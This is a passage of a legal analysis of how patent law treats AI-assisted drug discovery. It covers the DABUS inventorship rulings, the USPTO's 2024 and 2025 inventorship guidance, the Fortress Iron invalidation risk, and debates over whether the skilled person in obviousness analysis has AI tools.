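Australia is the only country where a court agreed with Thaler. A federal judge reasoned in 2021 that "inventor" is a word like "dishwasher", which can mean a person or a machine. A larger bench reversed that ruling in 2022 because the right to a patent has to begin with a person who can hold it. Managing IP's *Australia's top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* reports that the High Court then ended the case. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) notes that the High Court's judges had been less ready than the British judges to take Thaler's account of DABUS at face value.

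South Africa did grant Thaler a patent, but its patent office checks only that the paperwork is in order, as Baker McKenzie's *Do AIs Dream of Being an Inventor* points out. South African law also doesn't define "inventor", so the grant is weak evidence for Thaler's position.

Germany's ruling is the most useful for drug companies. Its Federal Court of Justice held in June 2024 that only a natural person can be an inventor, according to the legal news service MLex. But the court accepted a version of the form in which Thaler named himself as the inventor and stated that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The judges knew of no system that looks for inventions without human preparation or influence, and they were willing to treat a person who substantially influenced the result as its inventor. On that view, a company that uses AI to design a drug should nearly always be able to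 name an inventor.

### What US law expects of a person

To decide whether someone is an inventor, American courts ask whether that person conceived the invention. The idea in the person's mind must be definite and permanent, cover the complete, working invention, and be so clear that another skilled person could make the invention without extensive research. A general goal or research plan is not enough. For a chemical compound, the inventor must have in mind both its structure and a workable way of making it.

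An inventor does not need to know that the idea will work. Scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with AZT, an existing compound, and researchers at the US National Institutes of Health later confirmed that it acted against the virus. The Federal Circuit held in 1994 that this testing, however important, did not make those researchers joint inventors, because the idea was already complete.

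When several people contribute to the idea, courts apply three factors from a 1998 case, *Pannu v. Iolab*, and a joint inventor must meet all of them. The person must contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or to its first working version, which lawyers call reduction to practice. The contribution must not be insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention. The person must also do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art.

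Jeff VerHoef designed most of a harness for his dog but needed a way to connect its cord to the dog's toes. A veterinarian suggested a solution, and VerHoef built it and applied for a patent as the sole inventor. The Federal Circuit upheld the patent office's refusal because the veterinarian had also contributed significantly to the idea, even though VerHoef had been in charge of the project throughout. If a chatbot had suggested the same solution, there would have been no second person to name, and it is unclear whether VerHoef could then have received the patent.

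#### The patent office's two answers

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has answered that question in two different ways. Its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) applied the *Pannu* factors to people who work with AI. At least one person had to have contributed significantly to each claim in the patent, but the AI could have contributed too. The office accepted that software might do things that would make a person an inventor if a person did them. Under this approach VerHoef would probably have kept his patent, because he had designed most of the harness.

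The office also gave some rough rules. Posing a problem to an AI system is not enough to make someone an inventor, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. Recognising the output as an invention is not necessarily enough either, especially if any skilled person could see its value. A person who significantly changes the output or experiments with it successfully may be an inventor, and so may someone who builds or trains a system to solve a specific problem. Owning or supervising the system does not count.

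In November 2025 a new director, John Squires, withdrew all of this. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they "generate ideas". The office now uses the *Pannu* factors only to decide whether two or more people are joint inventors. When one person works with AI, it asks only whether that person conceived the invention in the traditional sense. The office also refuses to recognise the filing date of a foreign application that names an AI system as the sole inventor, so a company that named only its software as the inventor in South Africa could not rely on that date in the US.

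The new written test may be harder for applicants to meet, although the patent attorneys Rich and Borella (2025) expect examiners to apply the same case law more generously. Under the 2024 guidance, a person needed to have contributed a significant share of the idea, whereas a person working alone with AI must now have had the whole idea, including the part that came from the machine.

Who counts as the inventor depends mostly on whether an idea that someone reads on a screen becomes that person's own. If it does, a chemist who reads and understands a structure has conceived the molecule, and nearly anyone who uses the software could be an inventor. If it does not, an applicant in VerHoef's position who got the idea from a chatbot would fail. The office relies on the principle that inventors may use the ideas and help of others, which goes back to an 1853 Supreme Court case about Samuel Morse's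 telegraph. But Morse gathered information from books and experts and worked out the invention himself, rather than receiving a finished answer. The Congressional Research Service observes that the 2025 guidance is arguably less clear on cases where AI supplies some or all of the core idea than the earlier guidance was.

Neither set of guidance binds the courts, which apply the Patent Act and their own precedents. In Thaler's case, the Federal Circuit expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. Examiners presume that the people named on an application are the inventors, so most of these patents will probably issue without much argument. Courts will face the hard questions years later, when competitors challenge valuable patents.

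### Three answers that came from machines

The tests could give very different results for three recent discoveries. Nobody outside the projects knows exactly who contributed what, so these examples only outline how a court might reason.

#### Adalimumab for Castleman's disease

Adalimumab (Humira) is an antibody that blocks TNF, a protein that drives inflammation. Idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease is a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the body's own organs. Melanie Mumau and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025 that TNF signalling looked like a promising target in this disease. In parallel, an AI system scored how likely each FDA-approved drug was to treat each disease and ranked adalimumab first for this one. A patient who had not responded to other treatments then took adalimumab and went into long-term remission.

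Because adalimumab is an old drug, a patent could cover only the new use. The inventor would need to have thought of giving adalimumab to people with this disease. The researchers already suspected TNF, and doctors have only about five well-known drugs that block it. Getting from "block TNF" to adalimumab therefore takes ordinary skill, so the human contribution looks strong.

Jorge Goldstein and David Holman, patent attorneys at Sterne Kessler, see it differently. They stress that the software picked one drug from some 24,000 approved products. That figure makes the choice sound harder than it was, because many of those products contain the same ingredient and only a handful block TNF. When the researchers looked into TNF could matter more. If they did so only after they saw the ranking, they would have been explaining why the software's choice was right, and the doctor who tried the drug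 would look rather like the scientists who tested AZT.

#### The antibiotic DN1

DN1 is a harder case because no person knew the answer in advance. Aarti Krishnan and colleagues (*Cell*, 2025) had generative models design antibiotics without giving them a chemical fragment to start from. The models produced nearly 30 million structures. The researchers narrowed these down using their own criteria, then made and tested 22 compounds. One, DN1, acted strongly against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections.

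Before the software ran, the researchers knew which bacterium they wanted to kill and what properties they wanted, but that is a research plan, not conception. Whether they are inventors depends on what they did afterwards. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), a scientist who screened compounds and was the first to confirm that one was active was not its inventor, because Moffett had already thought of the structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), nobody had conceived the active compound before, and the patent office's appeal board held that the researcher who identified it among several candidates was the inventor.

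Recognising and testing a molecule can therefore be enough to make someone its inventor, provided nobody else conceived it first. In US law conception happens in a human mind, so a machine cannot have conceived DN1. If a court follows that logic, the people who picked out DN1 and showed that it worked are in the same position as the successful researcher in *Bergendahl*, and the rule that machines cannot be inventors would help the people who use them.

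Other precedents help the researchers. Courts accept that in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, an inventor sometimes forms a definite idea of the invention, and so conceives it, only when an experiment succeeds. In *Falana v. Kent State* (2012), a chemist who devised a specific way of making a family of compounds was a joint inventor of the compounds. Someone who had to invent a way to make DN1 could make the same argument, but someone who followed a standard method could not. A patent on DN1 would probably survive, but a judge would have to apply these precedents to a situation the courts did not have in mind when deciding them.

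Goldstein and Holman doubt this. They argue that researchers who only identified the problem may not be inventors, and that if the researchers and the software developed the idea together, the software is in effect a joint inventor, though not named as one.

#### Tencent's heat-stable enzyme

The third discovery, a heat-resistant chitinase, is the hardest to credit to a person. Chitinases are enzymes that break down chitin, the tough material in insect shells and fungal cell walls. In 2026 researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent described ORI, a system that proposes protein sequences and uses test results to improve its next proposals. After several rounds it produced a chitinase that still worked at about 85°C, far hotter than natural versions can tolerate.

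The researchers presumably knew from the start that a heat-resistant chitinase would be useful, but they did not know its sequence, and an inventor must have the specific sequence in mind to claim it. They may not even have recognised the answer themselves, as the DN1 team did, since the system used the test results to decide what to try next. People did some of the physical work, and Sino Biological supplied a method for making the proteins, but making a protein from a known sequence takes only ordinary skill.

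The remaining candidates are the engineers who built ORI. Under the 2024 guidance, they could have argued that they designed the system to solve a specific problem, but ORI is a general method for designing proteins. Their claim to this enzyme is therefore not much better than a microscope maker's claim to what biologists see through the lens. If a court applies the conception requirement strictly, this is the kind of patent most likely to fail.

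### How a missing inventor can destroy a patent

A US patent must name everyone who invented what it claims. The law lets owners correct mistakes in the list of inventors, but a mistake that nobody can correct makes the patent invalid, even if the invention is real and useful. The Federal Circuit held this in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026), a case about garden railings.

In 2013 Matthew Sherstad, the owner of Fortress, had the idea of selling vertical cable railings as ready-made panels, and an employee sketched a design. The cables in the prototype twisted when workers tightened them. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control company, Hua-Ping Huang and Alfonso Lin, suggested changes that solved the problem. Fortress adopted the changes and patented the design, but named only Sherstad and the Fortress employee as inventors.

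Years later Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, which learned during the lawsuit what Huang and Lin had done. Fortress agreed that both were joint inventors and added Lin to the patents. But Huang had left his job in 2016 without giving contact details, and Fortress could not find him. A court can correct a patent only after everyone concerned has had notice and a chance to be heard, and the judges held that this requirement covers a missing inventor. Fortress argued that naming one true inventor should be enough. The court disagreed, writing that in the statute "'Whoever' does not mean less than all", and Fortress lost both patents. In May 2026 it asked the court to reconsider in its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026).

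British law is more lenient. Lord Kitchin explained in the DABUS judgment that an applicant should not lose the patent because of a genuine mistake in naming the inventor. The risk to AI-designed drugs is therefore largely limited to the US, although that is also the most valuable market.

Goldstein and Holman argue that AI turns the Fortress problem into a trap with no way out. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

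1. A US patent is invalid if it names the wrong inventors and nobody can correct the error.
2. AI systems sometimes contribute as much to an invention as a human joint inventor would.
3. When that happens, the people on the patent conceived only part of the invention, so the patent names the wrong inventors.
4. Nobody can correct the error, because the law does not allow a machine to be an inventor.
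5. The patent is therefore invalid.

Fortress could have saved its patents by finding Huang, but a company whose missing contributor is software has no person to find.

Premises 1 and 4 follow from the cases, and premise 2 is hard to deny after DN1. Premise 3 is the weak point. The Patent Act requires a patent to name the *individuals* who invented something, so leaving out Huang was an error. Because software is not an individual, a list of every person who contributed is complete without it. The USPTO made this argument in its 2024 guidance, and nothing in the later version contradicts it.

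Goldstein and Holman reply that joint inventors are allowed to have partial ideas because their ideas add up to a whole one. If a chemist supplies half the idea and software supplies the other half, the human has contributed only half an invention. The 2025 guidance unintentionally strengthens this reply because it requires a person working alone with AI to know every element of what the patent claims.

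A court would probably reject the argument when a person had contributed something substantial. Accepting it would mean striking down a great many patents on useful inventions because of a gap that the Patent Act does not mention, and the principle about using other people's ideas offers an easy way to avoid that. The argument is much stronger when no person contributed enough to be an inventor, because the patent then names people who are not inventors and there is no real inventor to replace them. The law firm Crowell & Moring makes this narrower point in *Who Invented That?* (2026), and it would apply to inventions like the chitinase.

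### Whether a person will always have done enough

Many patent lawyers think AI will hardly ever produce an invention worth protecting without a human contributor. The American Intellectual Property Law Association told the USPTO that the core inventive ideas and decisions still come from people. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, disagreed, telling the agency that AI is becoming able to produce patentable contributions when a person has merely given it a problem.

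For drugs, a good deal supports the first view. Chemists usually steer the software, as they did for rentosertib, and the first molecules it produces usually need a lot of improvement. A company can also ensure a human contribution by having its chemists work on the machine's best structure and keep dated notes of their changes, which costs very little compared with a clinical trial.

People who contribute to a medicine do not necessarily contribute to the claimed invention, which for a compound patent is the molecule. The doctors who find the right dose and the statisticians who design the trials may create most of the molecule's value, but that does not make them its inventors. The argument that every valuable drug will have a human inventor assumes that the value and the idea come from the same people. Automated invention separates the two, because it lowers the cost of finding a molecule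 but not the cost of testing it.

US law assesses inventorship claim by claim, so the company might still have valid patents on a tablet formulation or a treatment method that its staff devised. However, competitors can often work around such patents.

Having chemists adjust the machine's molecule also works only while their adjustments improve it. If software becomes better than chemists at making these improvements, a company would have to choose between the best molecule and one with a clear human inventor. A token change, such as swapping one atom to create a paper trail, would be open to challenge as insignificant in quality. The chemist would also have to sign a declaration that they are an original inventor, which some might reasonably hesitate to do.

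Challengers will have better evidence than they had in older disputes, which often depended on people's memories of conversations. AI tools can keep dated records of each prompt and answer. Crowell & Moring advises patent owners to document the human contribution as it happens, and advises companies accused of infringement to ask how the owner used AI. If a company tells investors that its drug came from AI, challengers may also use that statement to dispute that its chemists invented the drug.

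### What a drug company would lose

How much a company loses without its compound patent depends on what regulatory exclusivity would still cover. The table uses the asthma tablet from earlier, which reaches the market 12.7 years after the company files its patent. It assumes the company has no other patents, both regulators approve the drug at the same time, and the FDA takes a year to review the first generic. The biologic follows the same timetable.

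| Medicine and market | Protection after approval with a compound patent | With no patent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet, US | 12.3 years | about 6 years | about 6 years |
| Biologic, US | 12.3 years | 12 years | 0.3 years |
| Tablet, EU, existing rules | 12.3 years | 10 years | 2.3 years |
| Tablet, EU, new rules | 12.3 years | 9 to 11 years | 1.3 to 3.3 years |

The damage would fall mostly on small-molecule drugs in the US, which would lose about half their protection. An AI-designed antibody would lose almost none there. Goldstein and Holman predict that investors will back away from AI-designed medicines because of doubt over their patents. That seems plausible for American small molecules, but judging by these figures, the doubt would probably matter much less for biologics.

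Adalimumab is a special case because several companies already sell copies of it, and doctors may prescribe a copy for Castleman's disease regardless of any patent or regulatory protection. Exclusive rights to that use would be worth little, even if nobody disputed who the inventor was.

The timing would make losing a patent worse. Generic manufacturers can first challenge a tablet's patents four years after approval, nearly 17 years after the company filed. By then the company has paid for all its trials, and it cannot file a new application because its own earlier one is prior art. The lawsuit would delay the generic somewhat, so even a patent that a court eventually invalidates has some value.

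#### Secrecy as a substitute

A company that doubted its patents might try to keep more of its work secret, but it could not hide the drug itself. The FDA requires companies to disclose what is in a medicine, and a competitor can buy the tablet and analyse it. Unlike a patent, a trade secret also gives no protection against a rival who reaches the same molecule independently, which becomes more likely when several companies use similar models on the same protein.

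Secrecy protects the knowledge behind a drug better than it protects the molecule itself. A company can hide its training data, models, list of failed compounds and many manufacturing details. Biologics are hard to copy without those manufacturing details, so secrecy gives them some extra protection. These secrets help a company find and make its next drug faster, but they do not stop anyone from copying the one it already sells. Secrecy also deprives other scientists of useful results, especially failures, which companies already have little reason to publish.

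Outside medicine, secrecy can sometimes replace a patent. A manufacturer that used a heat-stable enzyme inside its own factory, and sold only what the enzyme helped to make, might keep the enzyme's sequence secret for decades. If it sold the enzyme itself, a customer could work out the sequence. A drug company always faces this problem, because it has to sell the molecule itself to earn anything from it.

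## What counts as obvious when every researcher has an inventive machine

Even if a company can name a human inventor, it can patent a molecule only if the molecule was not obvious when the company filed. Unlike inventorship, which depends on what real people contributed, obviousness depends on what an imaginary ordinary chemist could have done. Lawyers disagree about whether that chemist should be assumed to have AI software. The answer could affect more patents than the inventorship rules do, because it would apply to every new molecule, including those that people design by hand.

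### How courts decide what is obvious

In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the US Supreme Court told judges to establish four things before they rule on obviousness: what the prior art contained, how the invention differs from it, how skilled an ordinary practitioner was, and whether real-world events offer evidence either way. For example, a solution probably wasn't obvious if several companies tried for years to find it and failed, but it probably was if three laboratories reached it in the same month. The Court did not specify how large a difference from the prior art is enough, and in *KSR* it rejected rigid formulas, so judges have a lot of discretion.

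To decide whether a new molecule is obvious, judges first identify the lead compound, the known compound that a chemist would have picked to improve. They then ask whether the chemist would have had a reason to make the particular changes that produce the claimed molecule, and a reasonable expectation that the result would work.

The choice of lead compound can decide a case. In *Takeda v. Alphapharm* (2007), a generic manufacturer argued that the diabetes drug pioglitazone was a small modification of a known compound. That compound had caused weight gain in tests, so the Federal Circuit held that a chemist would not have started from it, and Takeda kept its patent. Bristol-Myers Squibb lost its patent on entecavir, a hepatitis B drug. Chemists were already working from a closely related compound when the company invented entecavir, and the court held in 2014 that the change from one to the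 other was obvious. Researchers later found that the related compound was toxic, but that did not help the company because nobody knew it at the time of the invention.

A reasonable expectation of success does not require certainty. In 2007 the Federal Circuit invalidated Pfizer's patent on a particular salt of the blood-pressure drug amlodipine, reasoning that a chemist would have narrowed the 53 salt-forming ions already used in approved drugs to a few and tested them. In *OSI v. Apotex* (2019), the same court found that a patent on treating a common lung cancer with the drug erlotinib was not obvious, partly because of evidence that 99.5% of the drugs that had entered phase 2 trials for that cancer had failed.

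A patent owner can also defend a molecule that looks like an obvious variation by showing unexpected results, such as a potency 50 times that of the nearest known compound when chemists would have predicted little change. This defence failed for entecavir because the court did not think the drug's unexpected benefits outweighed the rest of the evidence.

#### The way an invention came about

In 1941 the Supreme Court required a new device to show a "flash of creative genius", and lower courts took this to exclude results of long toil and experiment. Congress abandoned the test in the Patent Act of 1952. The Act's section on obviousness now ends: "Patentability shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made."

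Under this rule, an examiner cannot reject a molecule merely because software proposed it, just as an examiner could not reject one that a laboratory found by screening thousands of compounds. But the rule concerns how the real inventor worked, so it does not determine whether the imaginary chemist would have had the same software and reached the same molecule. Hard work also does not make an obvious invention patentable.

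### Abbott's argument

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey who also helped to bring the DABUS applications, made the best-known case for giving the skilled person a machine in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019). He calls a machine inventive if its contribution would make a person an inventor. In outline, he argues:

1. The skilled person represents the average worker in a field and therefore has the tools that the average worker normally uses.
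2. Inventive machines will become normal research tools in one field after another.
3. These machines will find many solutions obvious that people do not.
4. More and more inventions will therefore be obvious, until few or none qualify for a patent.

Abbott mostly welcomes this result. Patents limit competition, and the public gains nothing from patents on inventions that would have appeared anyway. If the law kept judging obviousness by what a skilled person would find obvious without an inventive machine, average workers could routinely patent whatever their machines produced. He makes a partial exception for medicines because trials are expensive, but suggests that regulatory exclusivity, prizes or grants could replace patents there.

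Abbott expects the change to come in stages. At present the skilled person should be a researcher who uses software. Once machines do most of the inventing in a field, the skilled person should be the machine itself. As a first step, he would add "technologies used by active workers" to the Federal Circuit's factors for assessing ordinary skill, which include the education of people in the field and the speed of innovation.

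#### Applying the test

Abbott illustrates the test with a dispute between Mobil and Amoco over catalysts for refining oil. Mobil, which owned the patents, said the skilled person had a bachelor's degree and two or three years' experience. Amoco argued for a doctorate and several years' experience, since a more skilled person finds more things obvious. The court chose a master's degree and two or three years' experience.

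Under Abbott's test, the court would also ask how widely people in the field used inventive machines. If researchers still designed the catalysts but used software to search the literature and test variations, the skilled person would be the same chemist with that software. A catalyst that closely resembled one from another industry might then be obvious, because the software would find it and check whether it worked. If researchers normally just asked a machine for a catalyst that met their requirements, the court would ask what the machine would have produced.

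The court would then have to choose which machine sets the standard. Suppose one system has 35% of the market and another has 20%. If only the market leader's system counted, its users would find it harder to get patents than everyone else. Abbott would therefore include every machine above some market share and call an invention obvious only if all of them would find it so. Expert witnesses could testify about what the machines could do, or someone could run them. He suggests giving a machine all the public information but limiting its time, perhaps to a day, since a machine that produces semi-random designs would eventually come up with almost any design.

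Abbott wants applicants to disclose any machine that did the work of an inventor, so that the patent office can count the disclosures and learn when a field has reached this point. This made sense alongside his proposal to allow machines as inventors. Now that courts have rejected machine inventors, the disclosure would invite a challenge to the people named as inventors, and few applicants would make it willingly.

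### Whether the skilled person has the software

Abbott's first premise is the strongest. Courts never assumed that the skilled person still used a slide rule once computers were common, and European examiners already assume that the skilled person has the normal means for routine experiments in the field. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, made a similar comparison with computer-aided design in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). Even the Intellectual Property Owners Association, in *Comments regarding the impact of the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2024), accepted that AI may count as a tool like any other. Its members include Eli Lilly, Novartis and Pfizer, which have a lot to lose from a stricter test for obviousness.

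A machine that cannot be an inventor can still help set the standard for obviousness, because the skilled person in that test isn't an inventor either. The test measures what ordinary work in a field can achieve, which depends partly on tools such as microscopes. The USPTO classes AI with laboratory equipment for inventorship, and this strengthens the case for including AI among the skilled person's tools, because ordinary chemists have ordinary equipment. CCIA argued that it makes little difference whether the law treats the skilled person as a machine or as a human who uses one.

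The higher bar would also bind inventors who never use AI, because courts do not adjust the test to the person who filed the application. A chemist who spent three years working out a molecule by hand would lose the patent if an ordinary colleague with standard software would have reached it in a week. The law is already this strict with inventors who have missed an obscure thesis. In practice, a standard set by rich companies would be hardest on small laboratories that can't get the same tools. Haque (2024), in *Non-Obvious Razor & GenAI*, treats unequal access to AI within a field as a separate problem.

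#### What the skilled person already knows

Another objection is that AI doesn't change what counts as obvious, because the law already presumes that the skilled person knows the prior art. The objection is right in some cases. Software that finds a forgotten Russian paper on the same class of drugs doesn't make more inventions obvious, since in legal theory the skilled person has already read it.

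However, the presumption covers only prior art from the inventor's field and art that bears on the problem. A 1966 ruling describes an inventor in a workshop with the relevant documents hanging on the walls. Abbott would eventually remove the limit, since a machine can draw on every field at once. CCIA would only relax it, because software that models semiconductors might well use information about metals, but probably not about paint. The Intellectual Property Owners Association would keep the limit, because being able to find a document easily doesn't give an inventor a reason to look for it.

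The dispute over documents matters less for drug design than it seems to, because a generative model can propose a structure that appears in no document. Perfect knowledge of the literature would not give a chemist that structure, so presuming such knowledge doesn't make the model redundant.

### Which machine, and how much computing

Whether Abbott's second premise holds depends on the field. Drug companies commonly use software to predict how well a molecule will bind or dissolve, but far fewer can rely on a machine to produce a good finished candidate. Abbott proposes defining fields narrowly, so that the skilled person might be a machine in the search for new uses of old drugs but still a chemist in other drug research.

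It is harder to say which model is ordinary. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026), a study of the skilled person in AI drug discovery, points out that companies keep their models and training data secret and that results are hard to reproduce. Researchers also adjust models and choose the training data, so two ordinary chemists with the same software might get quite different molecules. Ni sorts the responses into three groups: keep the present test and rely on its flexibility, redefine the person or the skill, or replace the skilled person with more objective evidence. Some proposals in the second group would give the skilled person the best model available, which would set a much higher bar than Abbott's standard, based on machines with a large market share.

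Whether an invention is obvious depends as much on the computing budget as on the model. The researchers who found the antibiotic DN1 generated nearly 30 million structures, and a chemist who could generate only a thousand would have had a much smaller chance of finding it. If the law allows a day of computing, it has to specify whether that means a day on a laptop or on a thousand processors. The most defensible budget is what an ordinary team in the field was spending at the time of filing, although this would make patents harder to get every year as computing became cheaper.

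The Intellectual Property Owners Association argues that a model should count when judging obviousness only if it was available to the skilled person before the filing date. Under that rule, a company could patent the output of an unusually good in-house model, because nobody else could have reproduced it. Abbott accepts a similar rule for private data, which is not prior art, and expects such data to become the most likely source of patentable inventions. Both rules would reward companies for keeping their best tools and data to themselves, which conflicts with the patent system's aim of encouraging disclosure.

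### Judging the past with a later model

Obviousness depends on what the skilled person could have done just before the filing date, but a model trained later may have the answer in its training data. The application itself soon becomes public, and papers, trial results and news about a successful drug follow. If a model trained in 2030 proposes a molecule from a 2026 application, that is very weak evidence that the molecule was obvious in 2026. Even if the training data did not include the molecule, it may have included dozens of later papers showing that the target protein matters.

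The Intellectual Property Owners Association would therefore require proof that the model, its training data and anything it consulted all predate the filing. Insilico took a similar precaution when it tested its target-finding software on data from before a cut-off date. The rule is right in principle but will be hard to apply in lawsuits. If a patent on a molecule were filed in 2026, a generic manufacturer on the asthma tablet's timetable would first challenge it in about 2043, and would need a working 2026 model. Anyone can archive an openly released model, but only the developer can preserve one that runs on its own servers, and it has no particular reason to do so.

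CCIA would avoid the problem by not relying on any specific system. The patent office would instead recognise that AI has raised the general level of skill in a field and judge the invention accordingly. This is easier to administer, but it gives up the main advantage of Abbott's test, which is that someone could run it. Judges would again have to imagine what would be obvious to someone else, and this is probably even harder with a machine than with a chemist.

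#### The wording of the question

Whoever runs the model must also decide what to ask it. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, the Stanford law professor who co-wrote the study of American drug patents, raised this in *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018). She argues that identifying the problem is the hard part of many inventions, and that changing who solves the problem doesn't help a court decide how to word it.

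Rentosertib shows how much depends on what the model is asked. Someone could ask for a drug that slows lung scarring, or for a molecule that blocks TNIK and makes the contacts in the protein's pocket that Insilico's team specified. The second request contains much of what Insilico's staff and software worked out, so a correct answer would show only that the last step was easy.

European law has a similar difficulty. Examiners there identify the closest prior art, work out what technical problem the invention solves compared with it, and ask whether the skilled person would have solved it that way. They frame the problem after seeing the solution. *Generative AI and the Problem Solution Approach*, an article in epi Information, the journal of Europe's patent attorneys, argues against giving this problem to a language model and using the answer as evidence, because the skilled person is a legal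 fiction and the model is a real tool. It also argues that a solution a model could have generated is not prior art, any more than an article that somebody could have written but didn't. The second argument is clearly right, but the first is weaker because courts routinely use experiments and expert witnesses to work out what their fictional person could have done.

### Whether a prediction makes a molecule obvious

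Abbott's third premise conflates the ability to produce a molecule with the ability to give good reason to think that it will work. A machine may have the first without the second. A list of 30 million structures is hardly the finite set of predictable options that *KSR* requires before an invention counts as obvious to try.

CCIA uses a die to explain what should count as obvious. Nobody can predict the next roll, but everyone knows it will be a number from one to six. Similarly, a model's next molecule may be unpredictable even though nearly all its molecules work. CCIA argues that obviousness should depend on how likely an output is to succeed once someone tries it. It adds that current drug discovery tools may produce many useless outputs that people then have to sort through by experiment, so AI may raise the bar for patents less for drugs than for software. CCIA made this point in 2024,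 and better models would weaken it.

What counts as success depends on the type of patent. For a compound patent, it generally means that the molecule has the activity the chemist wanted, such as blocking a protein at a low dose, which models are getting better at predicting. For a patent on treating a disease, it means helping patients, which models predict much less well. Even if software could design a strong inhibitor on demand, the 99.5% failure rate that saved the erlotinib patent would still be good evidence that a treatment was not obvious. Inventive machines therefore most threaten compound patents, which give a drug its strongest protection, and least threaten the weaker patents on methods of treatment.

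Better prediction would also make it harder to defend a patent by pointing to unexpected results. If a standard model forecast that a small change would make a compound 50 times as potent, the patent owner could hardly call the improvement surprising. Ni suggests that applicants could instead rely on a newly discovered target or an unexpected improvement in another property, but regards both options as temporary because they depend on what the models can't yet do.

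The Intellectual Property Owners Association argues more broadly that courts describe the skilled person as someone who follows conventional wisdom and does not set out to innovate. On this view, a person who asks a machine for a new drug is no longer ordinary. This objection is persuasive while such requests are unusual, but much less so once running the software is routine, because the person who does so is then following conventional wisdom.

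### Whether the bar would rise until little is patentable

Abbott allows more exceptions than his article's title suggests. People could still get patents by using an unusual insight, a machine better than the standard ones, or data nobody else had. He expects these exceptions to narrow as machines improve, and believes everything would be obvious to a sufficiently intelligent machine.

Ouellette doubts that the skilled person is the right means of accounting for inventive machines. Few cases depend on exactly how skilled that person is, so changing the level might have little practical effect. That is probably true when the dispute is over a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, but the difference between a chemist with and without a machine that designs drugs is far larger and could decide many more cases.

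Her stronger objection is that courts judge obviousness by how hard the invention was to think of, while economists ask whether anyone would have produced it without the promise of a patent. Many promising drug candidates are already easy to think of, she argues, yet companies still need patents on them to pay for clinical trials. Assuming a cleverer imaginary chemist would worsen this mismatch by making such drugs even harder to patent.

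Abramowicz and Duffy (2011), in *The Inducement Standard of Patentability*, rely on a passage in *Graham* to make the test whether an invention would have appeared without the incentive of a patent. Abbott has some sympathy with this and thinks courts might look more at what an invention cost to develop and how likely it was to succeed. But nearly everything gets invented eventually, so a court would have to decide how many years of delay without the incentive would justify a patent, and then estimate that delay for an invention that already exists.

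The debate tends to overlook a benefit for applicants. Enablement is judged by the same skilled person as obviousness, and if that person has better tools, a patent needs to explain less because the reader can work out more without undue experimentation. CCIA and the Intellectual Property Owners Association both accept that AI could have this effect. A more capable skilled person would therefore make patents harder to get but could allow broader claims in those that are granted.

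### Two results from one model

Suppose a company claims a new molecule, M, that blocks a protein involved in asthma, and a generic manufacturer argues that M was obvious. Both sides agree on which AI design model was standard on the filing date, and an archived copy still runs. Experts give the model the protein's published structure and ask for a ranked list of inhibitors.

In one version of the story, M appears in the top 20 in nine runs out of ten. Insilico makes 60 to 200 molecules per project, so an ordinary team could make all 20. That team would have had about a 90% chance of making M after a single run. Ten runs is a small sample, so the true rate could be as low as 56%, but more runs would cost little. The court would also need to know how many of the other 19 molecules work. If most do, the chemist had good reason to expect success from each one. If only M does, each had a 5% chance,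 and the court must decide whether it is enough that testing all 20 would probably have found one that works. The amlodipine ruling suggests it may be.

In the other version, M appears once in a million outputs. If the team generated a million structures, there would be a 63% chance that M was among them. With 30 million, M would almost certainly appear. But the team cannot make a million molecules, and if it made 200 at random, its chance of making M would be 0.02%. If good scoring software reliably placed M among the best 1,000 of the million, and the team made 200 of those, the chance would be about 13%. If the software placed M in the best 200, the chance would be 63%. A court would therefore have to look at the whole process of generating, ranking and testing, not only at how often a model generates a molecule.

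| Approach | Top 20 in nine runs of ten | Once in a million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional skilled person without AI | Patent stands unless known compounds pointed to M | Same |
| Skilled person with common AI tools (CCIA) | Obvious if most of the model's suggestions work | Not obvious, since nobody could try them all |
| Standard machines reproduce it (Abbott) | Obvious if the other standard machines also find M | Not obvious, unless a day's work includes M and ranks it highly |
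| Economic test (Abramowicz and Duffy) | Obvious if someone would soon have developed M without a patent | Same test, but a patent is easier to justify if the search was expensive |

The economic test can favour a patent in either version if the court counts the cost of clinical trials as well as the cost of finding M. The other three approaches ignore the cost of trials.

### What patent offices and courts have done

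The USPTO has been asking about this since 2019. Its 2020 report found that many respondents expected AI to change how the office assesses ordinary skill, though some argued that machines are not "persons" and so would not affect it. A 2023 consultation produced more extreme suggestions. Some respondents thought using AI should never make an invention more likely to be obvious, while others wanted the office to treat whatever AI contributed as obvious, or at least to presume so unless the applicant proved otherwise.

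In its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the USPTO asked how to identify the AI tools in common use, whether a model's training date matters, and how AI affects "obvious to try" and the expectation of success. Technology companies, drugmakers and trade groups disagreed in their answers, according to Kass's *AI Prior Art Is Either Nothing New Or A Red Flag* (2024).

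The office has so far kept the conventional test. The patent lawyer Mike Messinger describes a public session on AI in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*. Officials there explained that the language models the office is building for examiners must assume that the "person having ordinary skill in the art" (PHOSITA) lacks a wide-ranging AI tool, and that the office is watching the case law. Examiners will therefore use AI to help judge what would have been obvious to somebody without such a tool. This approach is defensible for applications filed when few researchers had these tools, but it becomes less so with each year's filings.

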